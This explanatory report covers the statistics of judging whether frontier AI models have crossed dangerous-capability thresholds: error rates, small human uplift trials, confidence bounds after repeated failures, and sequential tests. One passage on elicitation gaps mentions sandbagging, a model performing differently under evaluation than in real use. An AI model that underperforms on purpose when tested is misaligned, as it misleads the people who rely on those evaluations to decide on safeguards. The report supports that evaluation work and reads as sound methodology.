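# Statistical uncertainty and error costs in deciding whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold

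## What is being decided when a developer says a model has or has not crossed a threshold?

In a frontier AI safety framework, a company that builds the most capable AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve had done so, nine of them with capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and describe how they define and assess their thresholds. New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act also built on the companies' frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

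A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, stated in advance, at which a developer says stronger safeguards are necessary. Stating the level is easier than judging whether a model has reached it, because the evidence comes from short tests, small human trials and graders who disagree, and the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The developer's determination that a model has, has not or may have crossed the threshold is therefore based on noisy evidence, and some determinations will be wrong.

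### What a threshold sets off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). A model that reaches High needs tighter security during development, and before OpenAI releases it, it needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development as well, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

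Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar arrangement. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied in May 2025 allowed the company to release a model if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the stronger safeguards were already running. A model that scored just under a threshold would not meet the first condition.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still pairs thresholds with protections, but it now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following unilaterally. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That summer, OpenAI still applied the April 2025 definitions to Astra, then its most capable upcoming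 model.

### Scores that stand in for an ability

Developers cannot directly observe the ability that a threshold describes. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about whether a model can give meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and no one can run an experiment in which novices actually create one. Developers instead use substitutes such as exam questions on virology, planning exercises, design tasks for software agents, and long conversations between the model and biodefence experts.

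OpenAI describes its automated tests as proxies and sets an "indicative threshold" for them beforehand, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, then reviews the results along with other relevant evidence. It can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or outside testing. It sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, who may reject it.

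A threshold is described in words and the evidence is a set of numbers, so developers have to judge whether the numbers show that a model has crossed it. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it could not yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations would show this. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves open how to make such determinations and describes capability as "an indirect proxy for risk". Developers therefore have to make two inferences, from score to ability and from ability to danger, and the statistics below help only with the first.

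Anthropic's threshold for automated research does not fit this pattern. It is met if, among other conditions, the company observes or *expects* a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to the automation of research. In a filing to US regulators on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In a test report dated the day before, it had judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since the report concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

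### The two errors

Suppose that someone did know the truth about each model. Every determination would then land in one of four boxes.

| | Developer judges the model above the threshold | Developer judges the model below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is truly above** | Crossing caught | Missed crossing (false negative) |
| **Model is truly below** | False alarm (false positive) | Model correctly cleared |

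Sensitivity is the share of models past the threshold that the developer catches, and specificity is the share of the remaining models that it clears. If a developer tests 20 models, 5 of which have crossed the threshold, and it catches 4 of those 5 and clears 9 of the other 15, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 60%. Both figures are needed to judge its decisions, because a developer that said every model had crossed would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

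OpenAI says it wants tests with "high precision and high recall". Recall is another name for sensitivity. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which is 4 out of 10 in the invented example.

A developer cannot fill in this table from its own records, because it does not know which row a model belongs in. It has to estimate the error rates using a statistical model of how test scores behave.

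### A movable cut-off

The decision is usually described using signal detection theory. Each model is assumed to have a true score, which is the average it would get over endless runs of a test. Any single run lands somewhat above or below that average by chance, and the scores from many runs form a hump centred on it. A model above the threshold and a model below it produce two humps. If the noise is large compared with the distance between them, the humps overlap, and a score from the overlap could have come from either model. The developer has to decide from the score which side of the threshold the model is on, and does so by setting a cut-off.

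In this example with invented numbers, the threshold is a true score of 50, and the developer treats any test score of 50 or more as a crossing. The test's only fault is noise, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from its average) of 5 points. A model with a true score of 55 is one standard deviation above the threshold. About 16% of a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation below its centre, so this model will score below 50, and the developer will miss the crossing, about 16% of the time. The developer is equally likely to conclude wrongly that a model with a true score of 45 has crossed.

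The developer can move the cut-off without changing the threshold. The next table shows the result under the same assumptions, and then with the noise reduced to 2.5 points.

| Cut-off | Missed crossing, model truly at 55 | False alarm, model truly at 45 | Missed crossing, noise halved | False alarm, noise halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 2% | 50% | under 0.1% | 50% |
| 47.5 | 7% | 31% | 0.1% | 16% |
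| 50 | 16% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| 52.5 | 31% | 7% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 55 | 50% | 2% | 50% | under 0.1% |

As the table's columns show, moving the cut-off lowers one error rate only by raising the other, so lowering both requires a better measurement. A developer that lowers its cut-off from 50 to 45 misses the dangerous model only 2% of the time, but flags the harmless one in half of its tests.

Choosing which score to report can have much the same effect as moving the cut-off. For one of its virology tests in 2025, Anthropic reported the best score among several versions of the model saved during training. Taking the highest of several noisy scores, like lowering the cut-off, reduces missed crossings but increases false alarms.

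The error rates also depend on how far the model is from the threshold. With the cut-off at 50 and the noise at 5 points, a model whose true score is 65 scores below the cut-off about once in 700 tests, while a model whose true score is 51 does so 42% of the time. A test therefore has no single sensitivity. Developers test successive models whose abilities grow step by step, so some of those models will be close to the threshold, where the test is least reliable.

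### Random error and systematic error

Averaging repeated runs of a test reduces this kind of noise. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's average and the average that endless data would give. For independent runs, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. Four runs of the invented test reduce the standard error from 5 points to 2.5, the value used in the half of the table where noise is halved.

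A confidence interval is the range of true values compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions. An average of 53 over four runs gives an interval of about 48 to 58, which includes the threshold of 50.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the developer declares a crossing only when the whole 95% interval lies above 50, it will detect a model whose true score is 55 about 17% of the time with one run, 52% with four and 98% with sixteen. Failing to detect a crossing with one run is therefore almost no evidence that the model has not crossed.

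Scores on real tests vary in this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports results on 33 questions about biological weapons. Claude Opus 4, the stronger of the two new models, beat experts on 17 questions, while its weaker predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had beaten them on 18. Anthropic described the test as highly variable because human graders had marked the answers, and did not conclude that the new model knew less.

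Systematic error pushes every run the same way, so more runs do not shrink it. Suppose again that the invented model's true score is 55, but the testers draw out 10 points less than a skilled and persistent user could. This shortfall is called an elicitation gap. The model's scores now centre on 45, and the result falls below the cut-off 84% of the time with one run, 98% of the time with four, and almost always with sixteen. The extra runs make the developer more confident in the wrong answer, and a confidence interval does not reveal the problem because it covers only random error.

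Several things can cause such a gap. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will appear to lack knowledge when it is only refusing, so both companies try to test versions that seldom refuse. Users may later find better tools and prompts than the testers had, so OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI also lists sandbagging, where a model performs differently under evaluation than in real conditions, among the abilities the company is still learning to measure.

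Bias can also inflate a score. When Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently.

Tests that measure a dangerous capability more directly tend to have more random error. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a range of methods. In one of the cheaper ones, a developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it already considers safe. In one of the more expensive ones, novices attempt a simulated attack, some with the model and some without. A benchmark can have hundreds of questions and little random error, yet bear only loosely on whether anyone could build a weapon. A simulated attack is much more direct evidence, but it may have only ten people in each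 group.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Developers have built part of this asymmetry into their tests. In May 2025 Anthropic divided its evaluations into two kinds. A rule-out evaluation aims to show that a model is below a threshold. If the model misses certain performance targets, the company concludes that it lacks the relevant ability. A rule-in evaluation aims to show that a model has crossed the threshold. It sets a higher bar, requiring consistent and reliable performance, and usually includes a human uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Rule-in evaluations are much harder to run, and most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out evaluations.

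A model can fail to be ruled out as dangerous without being ruled in. One reason is that a rule-out test checks for something a dangerous model would need, such as knowledge of textbook virology. A model without it is very probably safe in that respect, but a model with it may still lack everything else the task requires. On a virology exam with images, Anthropic set the line at 22.1%, the average score of human experts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten that, and Anthropic had released it with ordinary safeguards. Passing the exam removed one reason for thinking the model safe, but it did not show that the model was dangerous, and adding more exam questions would not have shown that either.

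The other reason is statistical. The invented average of 53 has an interval of 48 to 58, so the true score could be below or above 50. Anthropic allowed for such results on a pair of long virology tasks by setting two cutoffs. A score under 50% ruled the model out, a score over 80% ruled it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, which ruled it in, and 72% on the other, which called for more evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, so both of its results called for more evaluation.

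Anthropic nevertheless cleared Sonnet 4 based on all the evidence. It gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The zones defined what a single test could show, and Anthropic's determination about each model was a further judgment.

Developers have often remained undecided about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even as models have improved. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to make novel ones. Outsiders can also judge a model differently from its developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with extensive access to non-public data, concluded that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models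 was low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Further testing sometimes settles whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it tightened its controls on that basis (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). More tests followed, including expert-led ones in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI judged that the model met the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

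## How much can a small human uplift trial show?

A human uplift trial usually compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet, and reports the uplift as a ratio or a difference. These trials are slow and expensive, so most are small. A developer may have to judge a model on the work of about twenty people.

### Anthropic's planning trial

For its May 2025 models, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. Other participants also had Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, and the grading adds some noise to the results.

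Anthropic judged that uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable and that uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13% and the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%, so the uplift was 2.53× for Opus 4 and 1.70× for Sonnet 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic interpreted the trial as showing that Sonnet 4 was below the 2.8× threshold and that Opus 4 was too close to it to be sure.

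With a control group at 25%, no model could have reached 5×, because a perfect score is only four times 25%. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, was also out of reach if it means the difference between the two groups' scores, since that difference could be at most 75 points. The only threshold within reach was 2.8×, which corresponds to a score of 70%, 7 points above the Opus 4 group's score.

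### An interval for the uplift ratio

Whether 2.53× is really below 2.8× depends on the noise in both scores, and Anthropic does not explain what its ± figures measure. They could be the standard deviation of individual scores, half the width of a 95% confidence interval, or the standard error of the average. The calculation below is not Anthropic's. It assumes nine people per group and treats the logarithm of the ratio as following a bell curve, which is a common approximation. If ± is a standard deviation, the steps are:

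1. Divide 13 by the square root of 9. The standard error of each group's average is 4.3 points.
2. Express each standard error as a share of its average: 4.3/25 = 0.173 for the control group and 4.3/63 = 0.069 for the Opus 4 group.
3. Combine the two shares: √(0.173² + 0.069²) = 0.186. This is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm.
4. Multiply by 1.96 for a 95% interval, which gives 0.365, and undo the logarithm: e^0.365 = 1.44.
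5. Divide and multiply the ratio by that factor. The interval runs from 2.53/1.44 = 1.8 to 2.53 × 1.44 = 3.6.

For the other two meanings of ±, only the standard error in step 1 changes.

| If ± means | Standard error of control average | 95% interval, Opus 4 (2.53×) | 95% interval, Sonnet 4 (1.70×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 4.3 points | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 6.6 points | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
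| Standard error | 13 points | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

All three intervals for Opus 4 contain 2.8, so the trial doesn't show whether the model's uplift is above or below that value. The intervals are also slightly too narrow, because the bell curve understates the uncertainty in groups this small. The usual correction, the t-distribution, widens the interval of 1.8 to 3.6 to about 1.7 to 3.8.

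Other figures in the same document suggest what ± means. Anthropic reports refusal rates of about 98%, measured on tens of thousands of prompts, with ± figures of about 0.3 points. Individual outcomes there would have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so ± in that table must describe the uncertainty of the average. In the planning trial, ± is unlikely to be a standard error, because a standard error of 13 points in a group averaging 25% would imply a standard deviation of 39 points, and nearly everyone would have to score either 0 or 100. If Anthropic used the sign consistently, it therefore probably marks a confidence interval, and the likeliest interval for Opus 4 is 1.4 to 4.4. The interval for Sonnet 4 would then reach 3.0, so the trial alone would not have cleared that model either.

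The control group accounts for 86% of the variance in step 3 because its average is small, so a few points of error change the ratio a lot. Under the standard-deviation reading, tripling the control group to 27 people would narrow the interval for Opus 4 to between 2.0 and 3.2, while tripling the Opus 4 group would leave it almost unchanged. Anthropic would have needed about 117 people in each group for the interval around 2.53 to just exclude the 2.8 line.

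### A larger trial with few successes

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a much larger trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to a group with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group with the internet but no AI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

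The researchers preregistered completion of three core tasks as their main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio, one completion rate divided by the other, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With the control group's 6.6% as the baseline, that interval ranges from AI lowering the completion rate to 1.6% to AI raising it to 17%. Two more successes in the AI group would have made its completion rate higher than the control group's.

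Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five of the trial's tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from weak assumptions about the effect and updates them with the data. The model estimated an uplift of 1.42× for a typical task of this kind (95% range 0.74 to 2.62) and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered one.

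Other results also leaned towards the AI group. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group, with a P value of 0.059. A P value is the chance of a gap at least this large if AI made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, against 62.5% of the control group, with a P value of 0.025. But that comparison leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed sessions, so it no longer compares the full randomly assigned groups.

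### How the trial lost its power

Active Site had planned for enough people. Its simulations before the trial suggested that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. The team wanted 90% power and accepted a 5% chance of declaring an effect that did not exist. A common approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

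Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected completion rates, z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, and z₂ is 1.282 for 90% power. The planned rates give 8.57 × 0.394 / 0.0467, or about 72, close to the team's figure of 75. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

The control group's success rate then turned out to be 6.6% instead of 18.8%. If a model doubled a novice's odds of finishing (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the success rate would rise by about 13 points from 18.8%, but by less than 6 points from 6.6%, to 12.3%. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% power to detect a tripling, so it would have missed a real doubling about two times in three. By the formula above, 90% power for a doubling would have required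 about 440 people in each group.

With five completions in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13, an observed uplift of 2.6×, to pass the team's significance test (calculated from the published numbers). Even if the AI group had finished at twice the control group's rate, the result would still have been "no significant difference".

Experts did not predict this result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) to forecast the results. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts for the core tasks were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

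One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, still considers it informative because it surprised most of the forecasters and gave the field a measured baseline for novices after years of argument. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run. Four new frontier models came out while the novices were at work. The trial may also understate what a determined person could do, since many participants were slow to learn how to use the models and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to one.

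### Ten volunteers, and two hundred questions

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. None had laboratory experience. They tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the o1 group finished, compared with one in the control group. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur 26% of the time. With one success in the control group, all five people using o1 would have had to finish for the result to be statistically significant.

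After a second attempt, the gap narrowed to four successes in the o1 group against three in the control group. The control count is uncertain, because the text describes only one further success in that group, which would make two. The results table lists three people in the control group who finished, but one of them failed the final check for the protein. One person in the o1 group also failed that check, so the confirmed successes were three against two. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, which probably reduced any difference between the groups.

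Romero-Severson and colleagues respond to this lack of power by abandoning significance testing for such studies. They argue that people and settings vary too much, and that researchers should record in detail where novices fail and how they use the model. That is a sensible way to learn how uplift happens. They add that nobody currently uses these studies for a go/no-go decision, but a developer with a capability threshold has to make one, and a detailed description of ten people cannot establish whether a model has crossed the threshold.

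Trials without laboratory work have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices questions and computer tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered about 200 questions, and 47 people with programming experience typically did one coding task each. Novices with AI were 4.16 times "more accurate" than those without it, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. On a virology exam, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it scored 5.1%, and experts scored 22.2%.

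The 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an uplift of about 3.4×. For a given odds ratio, the gap between the two grows as the baseline rises. Multiplying the odds by 4.16 from a baseline of 25% gives 58%, an uplift of only 2.3×. Treating Anthropic's planning scores as success rates and converting them to odds would give a ratio of 5.1 instead of 2.53, and the same data would appear to cross the 5× threshold. An uplift threshold therefore has to specify which ratio it uses.

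The study has other weaknesses. The ten people who answered most of the questions alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order. Answers from one person tend to be similar, so 200 questions answered by ten people provide much less information about novices in general than 200 novices would. A few participants found some of the questions online. On the longest virology task, the group with AI scored slightly lower (53.4% against 58.2%), but the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper and left a required part out of the instructions.

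Noise probably does not fully explain the contrast with Active Site's result, because the two trials measured different things. AI lets novices answer questions that they could not answer before, but laboratory work also requires manual skill and the judgement to tell when an answer is wrong. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, describes the evidence for uplift on laboratory tasks as mixed.

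### Two trials from 2026

The largest planning trial so far comes from Amazon. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased model on 527 novices, who planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. For each type of attack, one group of about 45 people planned with a search engine, another planned with the model, and another started with the search engine and revised the plan with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing how people had made them.

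Amazon set its criteria for material uplift before collecting the data. The gain had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures, and had to be at least 10% of the scale. The model had to produce such a gain both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. Only the radiological plans met the criteria. Amazon then retrained the model on that area and updated its content filter, and in repeat tests the model no longer met the criteria.

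Fixing the rule in advance stops a developer from choosing a standard that suits the result. But each added condition reduces false alarms and increases missed crossings. If the two comparisons were independent and each had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both would detect it only 64% of the time. In the chemical area, for example, the model improved only the operational side of existing plans, and the rule did not count this as material uplift.

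Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, by asking biologists with PhDs to write a laboratory protocol for a virus and counting how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. It would consider performance notable if the group with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 failures. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The control group had only six people.

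A line of this kind does not involve dividing by the control group's score, which was the noisiest part of the 2025 ratio. The best protocol had two critical failures, and at most two of the twelve had fewer than four. Given those facts and an average of 4.3, the standard deviation is at most about 2.5 and the standard error at most about 0.7 (calculated from the published figures). The average is therefore at least three standard errors above the line. Small trials work well when the result is this far from the line, but Opus 4's 2.53× was close to its line.

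However, a threshold based on quality alone does not measure uplift. A group of gifted biologists might average fewer than 1.8 failures without any model, while a weak group might average 1.8 or more even with a very helpful one.

### "No significant difference"

Significance tests assume that the model makes no difference, and researchers reject that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. In a small trial even a large gap is not very surprising, so they usually don't reject it. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 trial in which RAND, a research organisation, had 15 teams plan biological attacks with or without a model. RAND found no significant difference, with a P value of 0.64. That means the data fit well with no effect. They may fit equally well with a large effect, and the P value doesn't show whether they do.

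A developer that took "no significant difference" as clearance would have a safety test that gets easier to pass as the trial gets smaller.

In an equivalence test, the researcher first sets the smallest effect that would matter, and then assumes that the true effect is at least that large, rather than zero, until the data show otherwise. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against an upper bound and one against a lower bound. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having the whole 90% confidence interval between the bounds. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends this procedure for uplift trials that find no significant result, with policy-relevant bounds set in advance.

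A non-inferiority test uses only one of the two bounds. Medical researchers use it to show that a new drug is not worse than an old one by more than a stated amount. It suits a capability threshold better than an equivalence test because a developer clearing a model only needs to show that the uplift is not too large. The model passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift is below the threshold. A small trial gives a wide interval, so the model will usually fail, which means that too little evidence counts against clearing it.

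Active Site's results for mid-2025 models pass such a test with an upper bound of 2.8× but fail with one of 2×, because the 90% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.3 to 2.2 (calculated from the published 95% interval). The 2.8× bound comes from Anthropic's trial, where it was set for written plans. The results would also fail a test of equivalence within a factor of 2.8 in either direction, because the interval reaches down to 0.3, but that matters little here because the concern is that AI makes novices better at building viruses, not worse. Hong and colleagues similarly conclude that their pooled estimate excludes an average uplift above about 2.6×.

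The trial passed partly by luck. If AI had made no difference, and 6.6% of both groups could be expected to finish, a trial of this size would have passed the 2.8× test only about half the time. Otherwise, the developer would have had to treat a harmless model as one it could not clear. With non-inferiority testing, a small trial leads to more false alarms instead of more missed crossings, and a developer can reduce the false alarms only by paying for a bigger trial.

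### Planning for the smallest effect that matters

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend setting the size of the trial before it starts. They argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm in this field, so researchers should reverse their usual priorities. Researchers should choose the smallest uplift that would raise a safety concern and recruit enough people for at least 95% power to detect it, instead of the 80% or 90% they often accept.

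The table gives the number of people needed per group if 6.6% of the control group finished, as in Active Site's trial. The figures come from the formula above with a one-sided test and are rough, especially the small ones.

| Smallest uplift to detect | 80% power, 5% level | 95% power, 5% level | 95% power, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (6.6% to 33%) | 25 | 45 | 75 |
| 2.8× (6.6% to 18%) | 95 | 165 | 270 |
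| 2× (6.6% to 13%) | 250 | 440 | 725 |
| 1.5× (6.6% to 10%) | 860 | 1,500 | 2,480 |

The required sample size depends far more on the smallest uplift a trial is designed to detect than on the choice of power. Vaccaro and colleagues give 5× as an example, and at that level 45 people per group would be enough. Active Site's trial had 76 per group, which was more than enough to detect a fivefold effect but far too few to detect a doubling. A larger sample would not settle whether doubling novices' success is dangerous, because that depends on the threat.

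They also propose the ratio as the standard measure, and suggest flagging any trial in which the control group scores zero. The uplift is then infinite, which they take as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. In a small trial, the control group would often score zero by chance. If the true completion rate is 6.6% with or without the model, there is a 54% chance that nobody in a control group of nine will finish. In about a quarter of such trials, nobody in the control group will finish but someone with the model will.

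The last column of the table comes from a rival proposal. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which seeks common standards for uplift trials, sets the significance level for novel claims at 0.5% instead of 5%. The stricter level is meant to guard against fragile findings, since many published results in other fields fail to replicate. That is a reasonable precaution for a journal article claiming that AI improves some skill. For a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it makes alarms rarer, and it makes missed crossings more common unless the trial also grows by about two thirds. With Active Site's 76 people per group, the power to detect an uplift of 2.8× would fall from about 73% to about 37%.

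## What do repeated attempts prove when a model fails every time, or succeeds only sometimes?

Testing a model on its own is much cheaper than running an uplift trial, so a developer can give the model the same task 20 or 200 times and count the successes. The share of attempts that succeed is an estimate of the per-attempt success rate, the chance that the model succeeds on one try at that task. Zero successes do not prove that the model cannot do the task.

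### When every try fails

If the true rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance that a model fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with n failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 20 tries, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate p is 13.9%, or about one in seven. A model with that success rate would fail 20 times in a row 5% of the time. For n failures in n tries, the bound is roughly 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−3) is close to 0.05. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it gives 15% for 20 tries. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal version to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

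The next table uses the exact formula. The last column gives the chance of at least one success in ten attempts if the true success rate is as high as the result allows.

| Tries, all failed | Highest compatible rate | Chance of a success in ten tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1% |

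Ruling out a 1% success rate therefore takes 299 straight failures, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Real tests often use far fewer attempts. In May 2025 Anthropic asked its models to design DNA fragments for ten pathogens that would both assemble correctly and evade DNA suppliers' screening. No model managed both in any trial. If each pathogen counts as one independent attempt, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

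The bound also holds only for the test as the developer ran it, because, as Kaur points out, the success rate depends on the elicitation method and the scoring rule as well as on the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that when a frontier model scores 0% over many tries, the cause is usually a broken task, not an incapable model.

Better elicitation can provide more evidence than extra attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a method elicits the harmful result 90% of the time from a dangerous model and 10% of the time from an acceptable one. One failed attempt with that method is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 failed attempts on a benchmark where the dangerous model produces the harmful result once in 1,000 tries and the acceptable one once in 2,000.

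If the threshold is about whether a model can do something at all, one reproduced success is enough to show that it can, but no number of failures can prove that it can't. Anthropic's cutoff for the DNA task was of this kind, since a fully successful design for a single pathogen would have reached it.

### Showing that an ability is absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) uses a one-sided test for claims that a model lacks a capability, with the same logic as the non-inferiority test for uplift. The tester chooses a success rate that would matter and clears the model only if its results make a rate that high implausible. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too few attempts to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

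A useful test must also be able to clear a safe model. Suppose a developer wants to rule out a success rate of 1% and requires the model to fail all 299 tries. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of that limit, will pass only 74% of the time, and a model at 0.5% will pass 22% of the time. If the developer instead runs 473 tries and allows one success, a model at 1% is about as likely to pass as before, but a model at 0.1% will pass 92% of the time.

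Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose checking the result after every try and stopping as soon as it is clear enough. Their tool is the sequential probability ratio test, and when the ability is truly absent it needs up to 40% fewer tries on average. It works as follows, with invented rates:

1. Choose a success rate that would be dangerous, here 10%, and one that would be acceptable, here 1%.
2. Choose the tolerable error rates, here 5% for a missed crossing and 5% for a false alarm.
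3. Keep a running ratio of how probable the results so far would be at 10% to how probable they would be at 1%. It starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or 0.909, and each success multiplies it by 0.10/0.01, or 10.
4. Clear the model if the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Flag it if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19.
5. If the ratio is between those limits, run another try.

With these numbers, the sequential test clears a model after 31 failures in a row and flags it if it succeeds twice within the first 19 tries. The test takes about 40 tries on average for a model with a 1% success rate and about 24 for one with a 10% rate. A fixed-length test with nearly the same error rates takes 61 tries and passes a model with up to two successes. Sequential testing needs about a third fewer tries for the safe model and fewer still for the dangerous one.

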